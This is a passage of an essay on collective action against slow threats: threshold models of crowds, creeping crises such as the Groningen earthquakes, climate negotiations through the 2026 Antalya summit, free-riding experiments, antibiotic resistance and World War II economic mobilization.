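Even when everyone is paying attention, people may wait to see what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example is a riot, but he applied the same reasoning to strikes, voting and the spread of new technology.

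Suppose 100 people in a square are angry enough to protest, but each has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts shouting alone, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are protesting.

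If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still shouts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters and sees only one. The uprising shrinks to one protester, although 99 of the 100 thresholds are unchanged. The table also includes a crowd in which everybody is eager to act but nobody will go first, described by the sociologists Macy and Evtushenko (2020) in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*.

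| Thresholds of the 100 people | Average threshold | Number who end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 1 for everyone | 1 | 0 |

The crowd most willing to act does the least. Its members are like the pair in Ingham and Lovett's model, each of whom would join if the other did.

In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold, now expressed as a share of the crowd, is *x* or lower. If a share *r* is protesting in one round, a share *F*(*r*) protests in the next, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25%, and varied their spread. About six people in 100 end up taking part when the standard deviation is just below 12.2 percentage points, but nearly all do when it is just above that.

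Chance and friendship also affect whether a crowd acts. Suppose a city's population has evenly spread thresholds, and crowds of 100 form at random. About half of these crowds will produce no protester or only one, because they happen to lack people willing to protest first or second. Someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 of 100 people protesting will stay out. But if that person knows 20 of the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers, the apparent share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

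Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. This is another reason ordinary behaviour reveals little about latent control. A quiet population may be one person away from a mass movement or very far from one, and a successful uprising may have depended on someone who nearly stayed at home.

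Macy and Evtushenko doubted that large crowds are so fragile. In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly, but real people sometimes act on impulse or lose their nerve. In computer simulations, they drew crowds of 100 from a population at Granovetter's tipping point of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people deviated about 3% of the time on average, the crowds converged on full participation within about 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 needed only about ten rounds, because someone in a large crowd is likely to step forward by chance and set off the others. Groups of ten remained very unpredictable.

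This is encouraging for large populations that broadly agree and have time to wait, but less so for a dozen powerful governments, where much depends on who is in the group. People in the simulations could also withdraw as easily as they joined. Under a government that shoots the first protesters, acting on impulse is far more dangerous, and others who see what happens may stay at home.

### What people hide

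Granovetter took people's thresholds as given, but the economist Timur Kuran asked why observers, and often the people themselves, misjudge those thresholds so badly. Under a repressive government, people publicly support what they privately detest, which Kuran called preference falsification. Each person then sees a crowd of apparent supporters and concludes that opposition would be lonely and dangerous. Macy and Evtushenko list this among scholars' explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union came as a surprise.

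Kuran cites a survey taken in East Germany a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of respondents said the revolution had totally surprised them and only 5% said they had expected it. Many of the respondents had helped to bring it about. Once Mikhail Gorbachev had signalled that Soviet troops would not rescue the governments of Eastern Europe, protest became less dangerous, and many people's thresholds for joining in presumably fell, though no one could see this. Each Monday march in Leipzig then revealed a little more of the opposition that people had been hiding.

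People can hide indifference as well as anger. If worrying about a distant threat is respectable, some will tell a pollster they worry and then vote against any measure that costs them money. A survey can therefore overstate a society's readiness to act as easily as silence can understate it. Anonymous ballots and sacrifices, such as a day's pay lost in a strike, are better evidence than surveys or silence.

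### Threats that creep

A sudden disaster makes a collective response easier because everyone learns of it at once and can see that others have too, which gives each person some reason to expect others to join in. A slow threat alarms people at different times, and those who worry early may have given up before the rest begin.

How quickly evidence accumulates also matters. DeLeo and colleagues observe that swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 spread so fast that rising case counts acted much like a sudden shock. They argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event, because it did not surprise experts and was not confined to one place, whereas *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls it a prime example. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but Birkland's narrower definition has the advantage of separating dangers that are obvious from those that somebody has to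 measure.

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard study slow threats that they call creeping crises. A creeping crisis threatens widely shared values or the systems that sustain life. It develops over time and across places, smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it rises and falls, and authorities respond only partly or inadequately. Their examples include antibiotic resistance and climate change. Because the definition includes an inadequate response, it would be circular to cite creeping crises as proof that slow threats go unanswered. A fair test has to consider all slow threats, including those that people dealt with.

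The smaller events can leave people less alert to the threat, though they ought to serve as warnings. Officials treat each one as an incident, manage it competently and move on, and the attention it attracted fades. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2021), in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, add that societies often depend on whatever is causing the trouble. A Dutch case in their volume, by Alexander Verdoes and Boin, shows both problems.

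The province of Groningen lies above one of the world's largest gas fields, and in the 1980s gas supplied as much as 18% of Dutch state revenue. The region had no natural earthquakes, but small tremors began near the northern gas fields. Ministers suggested that fighter jets breaking the sound barrier had caused them. When a local geographer blamed gas extraction, the company extracting the gas, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, denied it and attacked him personally. An official committee accepted the connection in 1993 but put the largest possible earthquake at magnitude 3.3. One of magnitude 3.4 struck in 1997, and experts raised the estimate to 3.8 and later 3.9.

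Two later earthquakes had very different consequences.

| | Huizinge, August 2012 | Zeerijp, January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Cost of carrying on | Low compared with the revenue | About €1.2 billion already spent on compensation, and some €10 billion of work needed to strengthen buildings |
| Government's decision | Fourteen more studies, and no cut in production | An end to extraction |

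The Huizinge earthquake, which released about twice as much energy as the one at Zeerijp, led to about 2,500 damage claims and put the issue on the national agenda. The mining regulator advised cutting production as soon as possible. But households in four countries depended on the gas, and their equipment could not burn most imported gas unless it was treated first. The minister argued that cutting production by a fifth would lower the chance of a magnitude 3.9 earthquake only from 7% to 5.6%. In the year after the earthquake, the field produced a record amount of gas.

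By 2018 the courts had forced production down, a new law required the company to prove that it had not caused the damage, and the field no longer made economic sense. The government was also preparing to build more capacity for treating imported gas. In Kingdon's terms, the Huizinge earthquake supplied the problem before a policy was ready. The earthquake was probably still a major cause of the closure, since the protests and lawsuits that followed helped change the costs. Production stopped in October 2023, almost 37 years after seismologists recorded an earthquake near one of the region's smaller fields.

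### When the unusual becomes normal

A slow threat can also escape attention because people get used to it. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly coined the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for this problem in his field. Each generation of researchers took the fish stocks of its youth as the natural level, and so underestimated the long decline.

People's sense of what weather is normal shifts within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts that mentioned weather and compared the temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981 to 1990. People posted more about weather when the temperature was unusual for the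 place and season. But after about five years of similar departures from the old average, the same temperatures no longer drew extra comment. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

Extreme temperatures kept affecting people's mood even after people had stopped remarking on them. To test whether people had adapted, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. It was worse in extreme temperatures, even after five to ten years of exposure.

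A moving baseline can conceal a lot of warming. Suppose a place warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with what was normal five years before. Every year then seems 0.25°C warmer than normal, even after 80 years, when the place has warmed by 4°C. Natural variation easily hides a difference that small. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future and found that, on average, about 26% of years this century would seem cooler than expected.

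Posts show what people think is worth mentioning, and someone who no longer tweets about the heat may still believe that the climate is changing. Still, the study undermines the hope that personal experience of a slow change will eventually alarm people by itself. A long thermometer record keeps the same baseline unless somebody chooses to change it, but somebody has to keep that record and persuade others to look at it.

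### Slow threats that people did act on

Smoking is a slow threat that did eventually set off a collective response. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published evidence in Britain that linked it to lung cancer. The victims died one at a time, usually decades after their first cigarette, and no single disaster killed many of them at once. The US Surgeon General's report of January 1964 brought the evidence together, and its release became a public event. Officials chose a Saturday partly to get into the Sunday newspapers. Congress then required health warnings on packets and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12.5% in 2020.

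Attention to tobacco did not simply follow Downs's cycle. *A linear approach to issue attention* (2013) contrasts that cycle with an account by the political scientists Rogan Kersh and James Morone, who describe a build-up that can end in extensive government action. Medical evidence, social disapproval, self-help movements, hostility to users and to the industry, interest groups and finally a mass movement all contribute. Their list does not include a disaster, though several items on it depend on someone having counted the harm.

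Leaded petrol, on sale from 1923, is a second counterexample. American regulators began to cut the lead content in the 1970s, and between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. The regulators acted partly out of concern about poisoning, but lead also ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet new smog limits, so filling stations had to stock unleaded petrol anyway. As in Groningen, the change became much easier once a substitute was available. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

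So gradual threats can trigger decisive action, but in these cases it took decades, and the incentives were unusually favourable. A country that takes lead out of its petrol protects its own children whatever its neighbours do. Each country's own benefit exceeds its cost, in the terms of the polluted lake example, so governments face no collective action problem with one another. By contrast, when a country cuts its carbon emissions, most of the benefit goes to the rest of the world.

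Delay did great harm in both cases, but a remedy was still available. Algeria could still protect its children from lead in exhaust by acting in 2021, almost a century after leaded petrol went on sale. If a threat has a point of no return, people who respond that late may be unable to reverse it.

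## Climate change: understood stakes without full mobilization

Governments have understood the danger of climate change well enough to make treaties about it since 1992, so ignorance explains their inaction less well than it explains the early inaction on tobacco. Climate change is therefore the hardest case for the claim that people will change course once they understand the stakes.

### From Rio to Antalya

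Governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Its members, now nearly every country, agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but the convention set no binding limits on their emissions. They have met almost every year since 1995 to negotiate further steps.

| Summit | What governments agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
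| Rio, 1992 | Rich countries would aim to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000 | The United States emitted more in 2000 than in 1990 |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Rich countries would cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012 | The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | No joint decision; the summit only "took note" of an accord | Negotiators gave up on setting each country's limit by treaty |
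| Paris, 2015 | Keep warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C, with each country writing its own pledge | The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026 |
| Dubai, 2023 | A "transition away" from fossil fuels, the first such wording in a summit's main decision | Oil exporters have resisted repeating it |

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) October 2026 Emissions Gap Report, summarised in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Those rates imply emissions of about 37 billion tonnes in 1992, the year of the Rio Earth Summit, so the annual total has risen by more than half since then. Over the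 past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

Every year UNEP estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 if governments keep their current policies, and how much if they fulfil their pledges.

| Edition of the report | Present policies | Pledges fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
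| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Small changes in this table mean little. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of that year's improvement to a change of method and projected that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. The latest estimate for pledges comes from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A different UNEP report, published seven weeks earlier, put warming under present policies at 2.6°C (Borenstein, *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal ‘in the next few years’*, 2026).

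Long-term warming has reached 1.4°C, and UNEP now considers it impossible to stay within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit. The lowest path it still considers possible has about an even chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and bringing it back to 1.5°C by 2100. That path would require a 45% cut in emissions between 2025 and 2035. If every government kept its pledges, the cut would be 11–15%.

The annual summits have not closed this gap. At Belém in Brazil in November 2025, more than 80 countries asked for a roadmap away from fossil fuels. The final decision did not mention fossil fuels, and the Brazilian chair promised to draw up a voluntary roadmap outside the negotiations. A year later, at Antalya in Turkey, negotiators again produced a main text that did not mention fossil fuels, but it failed. The summit ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement, the first to do so since 2009.

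Observers disagree about who was responsible for the deadlock at COP31. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia for blocking any reference to fossil fuels, and says more than 130 parties refused to accept a text without one. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. The first account comes from an EU institution and the second from an advocacy group critical of rich countries, but both describe the same deadlock. It arose because the convention's members have never agreed on a rule that would let a majority decide.

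Governments that wanted to do more could still agree to it among themselves. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 countries signed a pledge at Antalya to raise electricity to 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035. The pledge is unenforceable, but oil exporters couldn't veto it.

### Leaving it to others

The most common explanation for this record is free-riding. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people in a large group will usually not act in their common interest, even if they agree on what it is, unless someone forces them to or offers rewards that only contributors receive. The economist Scott Barrett has applied similar reasoning to environmental treaties since the 1990s. Because no world government can make countries keep their commitments, he asks which treaties would survive if every country were free to leave.

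Suppose each of 100 identical countries can make a cut in emissions that costs it 2.5 units and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 1 unit. No country acts alone, because it would spend 2.5 to get 1. If three countries sign a treaty to make the cut, each gets 3 for its 2.5, a gain of 0.5. None of them has reason to leave, because the other two would then lose by continuing and would stop as well, and the leaver would lose its gain. A treaty of four is unstable because each member gains 1.5 by staying but would gain 3 by leaving, since the other three would still make their cuts. So three countries take part and 97 free-ride, although each of the 100 would gain 97.5 units if all took part.

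Raising the stakes can reduce cooperation in this model. If the benefit of each cut doubles to 2 units, a treaty already benefits two countries, so a third can leave without causing the others to stop. The stable treaty shrinks from three members to two. All countries act only once a cut returns more than 2.5 units to the country that makes it, and by then they don't need a treaty. Every government in the model knows exactly what is at stake, so this result is awkward for the view that people will coordinate when a danger becomes serious enough.

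Barrett concluded that treaties tend to be either narrow, with few members, or shallow, requiring little more than members would have done anyway. The Paris Agreement is broad, and it let governments decide how much to commit to. He thinks the ozone treaty did better partly because it restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

### Losers at home

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in "Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma" (2020) that governments give much less attention to what other countries do than the free-rider account suggests. Within each country, coal miners, oil companies and the towns that depend on them stand to lose a great deal from climate policy, while makers of wind turbines stand to gain. Aklin and Mildenberger argued that a country's policy depends mainly on which side has more power.

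Climate policy can reverse when the government changes. Australia put a price on carbon in 2012 under a Labor government, and its conservative successor abolished it two years later. The United States has entered the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice. In both countries, policy changed far more than the national benefit of cutting emissions or the behaviour of the rest of the world.

*The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* explains that the costs of climate policy fall most heavily on fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. Olson's theory explains why this lobbying works. A few firms that each stand to lose billions have a strong reason to fund a campaign, while millions of people who would each gain a little can leave the campaigning to others. So the public can face a collective action problem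 within a country as well as the one between countries.

### What evidence could separate the two accounts

Aklin and Mildenberger tested two predictions they drew from the free-rider account. Governments worried about free-riders should match their efforts to those of others, and they should do little where no agreement restrains free-riders. The record of climate policy showed neither pattern. But Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, objected that standard models of free-riding do not make these predictions, so the test cannot count against those models. Neither town on the polluted lake, for example, had any reason to match what the other did. A country may also make some cuts without any agreement, because cleaner air or lower fuel bills at home make them worthwhile.

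Aklin and Mildenberger defended their view in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). The exchange leaves both sides with a difficulty. If free-riding can occur whether governments match each other, ignore each other or act alone, then looking at whether they match each other won't show how much free-riding there is.

A sharper version of the theory can be tested. If the first cuts do the most good, a government should do less when others do more. In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) found the reverse. In records of climate laws from 199 countries and the European Union between 1990 and 2024, a country tended to pass more laws after other countries had passed more. He also studied American presidential elections, which changed what everyone could expect from one of the largest emitters.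 After Joe Biden won in 2020, the probability that a country would pass a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, against an average of about 12%. After Donald Trump won in 2016, other countries did not pass more laws to compensate, and the small fall in their lawmaking was indistinguishable from zero.

Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from each other. When one invests heavily in clean energy, others infer that the investment may pay off. He presents his results as correlations, though, and cheaper solar panels or pressure from a coming summit could have led many governments to act at once. The results also do not show that governments do enough, because all of them could raise their efforts together while each still ignored the harm its emissions cause abroad.

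The United States had an incentive to free-ride on other countries' emissions cuts under the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, but domestic politics determined whether the government acted on it. Under Barack Obama, officials assessing new regulations put the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50. From 2017 the Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and gave less weight to the future, which lowered the estimate to between $1 and $7. The Biden administration went back to counting damage worldwide.

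Powerful industries also defend local pollution. American coal companies and utilities fought limits on sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, but Congress passed them in 1990 and emissions have since fallen by more than 90%. Most of the benefit went to Americans. Industrial opposition alone therefore doesn't explain why carbon dioxide has been so much harder to control. A plausible reason is that the benefits of cutting it are spread across the world, though replacing fossil fuels also costs far more than cleaning their smoke. Domestic politics better explains why policy varies so much between countries and between governments. Free-riding helps to explain why even willing governments do much less than the worldwide damage would justify.

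The two accounts suggest different remedies. Governments could respond to free-riders by putting tariffs on goods from countries that do little, or by making their own promises conditional on those of others. To reduce domestic opposition, they could compensate miners and help new industries grow until these can defend the policy themselves. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger tested how the public responds to conditional promises, with experiments in ten major emitting countries. A government's pledges increased support for ambitious policy among people in other countries only when the pledges were unconditional. This is evidence against conditional promises, at least as a way to win over foreign voters, but it also shows that people care what other countries are doing.

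### Groups that had to reach a target together

Laboratory experiments can show how people respond to a common danger without lobbies or parliaments. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then saw what the others had given. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, everyone in the group risked losing all their remaining money.

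A fair share was €20 each. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Average amount kept if nobody gives | Amount kept if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | None |

At the lowest risk, the groups' failure made sense because the students expected to keep more by giving nothing. At the highest risk, everyone knew they stood to keep five times as much if the group succeeded, yet half the groups failed. Most failures were narrow, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*. Members of a group that narrowly misses its target have given nearly the full amount and still face the loss.

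So clear stakes helped, but they were far from sufficient. These groups had no coal industry, and the people who paid were the people who would benefit, which suggests that collective action can fail without the domestic conflict that Aklin and Mildenberger describe. When a later experiment, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, gave players between €20 and €60 to start with, the poorer ones gave up a larger share of what they had. Communication improved the results in another later experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*. It had no effect on determined free-riders, but it helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group had fallen behind.

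In Milinski's game, everyone knew how much was enough. "Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty" (2012), by Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg, tested what happens when nobody does. Groups of ten could propose a joint target and pledge contributions before they paid. Some groups knew that contributing a total of 150 units would avert a catastrophe, while others knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200. Most groups with a known threshold reached it, and uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. But groups that didn't know the threshold contributed, on average, less than 100 units, which was too little to avert the catastrophe wherever the threshold lay.

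Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose each of ten players would lose €15 in a catastrophe, and a unit costs €1. If the group is one unit short of a known threshold, whoever adds that unit pays €1 and saves €15. If the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of 100 points, one more unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That unit is worth 15 cents to the player who pays €1 for it, and €1.50 to the group. This is the same collective action problem as the polluted lake. A known threshold removes the problem by making each player's contribution decisive, provided the others do their part.

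The real climate looks much more like the uncertain game. Ice sheets and ocean currents may have points of no return, but scientists can give only wide ranges for them, and most damage increases with each tenth of a degree. Governments chose 1.5°C as a common line partly to have a definite target. But nothing sudden happens to everybody at that temperature, and a government that breaks its pledge can reasonably expect almost the same outcome as if it had kept it. More research might narrow the ranges, though it probably can't produce a threshold as clear as the one in the laboratory.

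Students playing for €40 are a poor model of governments. Governments bargain for decades, can build institutions and can punish each other through trade. But the students faced their loss within the hour, while a government that acts now will mostly benefit people who are too young to vote or not yet born.

### Cheap clean energy: steering or by-product?

Governments have nevertheless changed the outlook. When they signed the Paris Agreement, the world was on course for about 4°C of warming, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, compared with 2.8°C under present policies. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with helping to lower the projections and spread renewable energy. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. The International Energy Agency put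 investment in clean energy in 2025 at about $2.2 trillion, twice the amount going into fossil fuels. That is roughly 2% of world output, a large sum but far short of crisis mobilization.

Part of the fall in projected warming may only reflect earlier forecasts that were too gloomy. Fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago, and those predictions might have been wrong even if no government had adopted a climate policy. The price of solar panels is a better test of whether policy mattered, because its history is well known. The price has fallen by about a fifth with each doubling of the total number of panels ever made, so ten doublings cut it to about 11% of its starting level (0.8¹⁰). But those doublings required people to buy the early, expensive panels, and for a long time few would have done so without a subsidy. In 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed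 producers of solar power a high price for twenty years and charged the cost to electricity customers. Chinese manufacturers then expanded to supply this market, with help from their own government.

Some of the people involved in this were steering. The German parliament wanted to replace fossil and nuclear power, and its decision changed what later happened in countries that had no say in it. China's leaders also wanted export industries, cleaner city air and less dependence on imported oil. A household in Pakistan that puts panels on its roof because they are cheaper than grid power lowers emissions only as a by-product. Humanity has done poorly by Chin and colleagues' definition of control, since it set a goal and has not reliably achieved it. But the world would be on a different course if nobody had tried, and a few governments deserve much of the credit.

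Cheap technology also weakens the free-rider problem. Once solar power costs less than coal, a country gains by switching whatever its neighbours do, just as it gained by taking lead out of petrol. The conflict with domestic losers remains and may intensify, because cheap clean power threatens fossil fuel companies more than expensive clean power did. The dispute at Antalya suggests a similar conflict between states, some of which depend on oil revenue.

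The remaining work may depend less on such by-products. UNEP's path back to 1.5°C requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently this century, or about eight years of emissions at the current rate. A solar farm can sell its electricity, but buried carbon dioxide has almost no buyers, so removal again faces a nearly pure free-rider problem.

### Antibiotic resistance

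Antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs meant to kill them, is a creeping crisis with a similar structure. Each course of antibiotics benefits the patient or farmer who uses it, but the resistance it encourages can spread to anyone. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of the danger in his 1945 Nobel lecture. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimated in The Lancet in 2024 that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and played a part in 4.71 million. It expects them to cause 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050 if present trends continue. Few families would recognise these deaths as a single threat, because doctors usually describe them as pneumonia, sepsis or complications of surgery.

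Commitments on antibiotic resistance have been weaker than those on climate, even though no industry as powerful as oil stands in the way. The World Health Organization's members adopted a global action plan in 2015. Most countries have since written national plans, but only about one in ten had a dedicated budget for its plan by 2023. Some governments have done a good deal on their own. The European Union has banned the use of antibiotics to fatten livestock since 2006, and Britain has cut sales of antibiotics for farm animals by more than half since 2014. At the United Nations in September 2024, governments promised to reduce deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030. An early draft also called for cutting antibiotic use in farming worldwide by at least 30%, but negotiators replaced that figure with a promise to reduce use "meaningfully".

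## How states turned whole economies to war, 1939 to 1945

At the height of the Second World War, every great power except Italy put more than 40% of its output into fighting. By comparison, clean energy now takes roughly 2% of world output. No society has matched that wartime mobilization in a crisis since, and people often cite it to argue that governments could do far more than they normally do.

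### How much, and how fast

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares military spending in six countries as a percentage of national income. The table ranks the countries by their highest share.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
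| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |

The Soviet figures use fixed prewar prices. Weapons became much cheaper during the war and food much more expensive, so wartime prices would greatly understate the war effort.

Production rose more slowly than spending because countries first had to build and equip the factories. The next table combines Harrison's figures for the armed forces with estimates of munitions output in billions of dollars at 1944 American prices. In *Resource mobilization for World War II*, Harrison (1988) took the munitions estimates from Raymond Goldsmith, a wartime official.

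| | Full-scale war from | Largest armed forces | Munitions in 1940 | Highest annual output | Year first reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1941 | 11.4 million | 1.5 | 42 | 1944 |
| Britain | September 1939 | 5.1 million | 3.5 | 11 | 1943 |
| Soviet Union | June 1941 | 12.2 million | 5 | 16 | 1944 |
| Germany | September 1939 | 9.5 million | 6 | 17 | 1944 |
| Japan | July 1937 | 7.7 million | 1 | 6 | 1944 |

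The United States started furthest behind. In 1939 it had fewer than 350,000 people in uniform, and soldiers on manoeuvres used broomsticks as rifles and trucks as tanks, according to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*. American output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, about two years after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. British output took about four years from the outbreak of war to peak and German output about five, although Germany had made as many munitions between 1935 and 1939 as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union combined.

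Much of what the Americans put into the war had been idle. Official unemployment was 14.6% in 1940. Real output then grew by about half, and this growth supplied two-thirds of the increase in war spending. In Britain, growth supplied just over half of the increase. The Soviet economy had no such slack, and the German invasion cut its output by more than two-fifths between 1940 and 1942. The Soviet government could arm its soldiers only by taking resources from civilians who were already poor.

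### How the United States did it

American mobilization began haltingly before Pearl Harbor. Congress introduced conscription in September 1940, after the fall of France, and in August 1941 the House of Representatives voted by a margin of one to extend the conscripts' service. Army planners had spent two decades preparing for "M-Day", when the country would declare war and mobilize all at once. President Franklin Roosevelt never used their plans, which would have given military officers great power over industry. He created a series of civilian agencies instead, and Gropman counts four that had failed by Pearl Harbor.

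In January 1942 Roosevelt set up the War Production Board under Donald Nelson, an executive at the retailer Sears. The board could compel any manufacturer to accept war orders and could requisition property. However, Nelson let the army and navy keep placing their own contracts. By mid-1942 they had ordered goods worth more than everything the country had produced in 1941.

One of Nelson's first orders stopped the production of civilian cars, and the last car left the line on 10 February 1942. The car industry employed more than 500,000 people and used 80% of the country's rubber. During the war it made more than half of all American aircraft engines, 80% of tanks and tank parts, and about a fifth of all munitions. Smaller firms converted too. International Silver, which had made tableware, was soon making surgical instruments, automatic rifles and, at its peak, three million petrol bombs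 a month.

Metal was harder to manage than factories. Officials first gave each contract a priority rating, and a manufacturer had to complete an A-1 contract before an A-2. But an official who gave a low rating risked blame if the goods arrived late, so A-1 ratings multiplied until the government had to invent higher ones. In *The Paradox of Planning*, Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) write that the top rating became a "hunting license" for materials, which didn't ensure that there was enough metal for everyone who held one. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, quotes American officers who warned in March 1942 that there would be "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns" and ships held up for lack of steel plate.

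### One quarter's steel, copper and aluminium

The Controlled Materials Plan replaced the ratings for these three metals with something like a bank account. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) instructed that no agency was to overdraw its allotment. The plan came partly into force in April 1943 and fully in July, and worked in five steps:

1. Manufacturers listed the metal that went into each product, including waste. Subcontractors sent their lists to the main contractors, who added their own and sent the total to the government agency that was buying the goods.
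2. Each agency told the board how much metal its programmes required. There were seven such agencies at first, including the War and Navy Departments, and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).
3. A committee compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment for the quarter.
4. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided the allotment among its contractors, who passed on part of their shares to their subcontractors.
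5. A mill accepted an order only if it carried an allotment number. Cheats faced a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

Suppose the army wants 1,000 tanks and the air forces want 2,000 bombers. The amounts of metal below are invented and in tons.

| | Steel | Copper | Aluminium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| One bomber | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Request for 1,000 tanks and 2,000 bombers | 50,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
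| Expected supply | 45,000 | 4,500 | 24,000 |
| Allotment for 925 tanks and 1,600 bombers | 45,000 | 4,125 | 24,000 |

There is enough aluminium for only 1,600 bombers, which need 8,000 tons of steel. That leaves 37,000 tons, enough for 925 tanks. The generals can have one more tank for every eight bombers they give up. Under the old system, manufacturers with top ratings might have started all 2,000 bombers and finished far fewer. The half-built ones would have used steel that the army needed.

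The real requests always exceeded the supply. In one quarter, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel alone.

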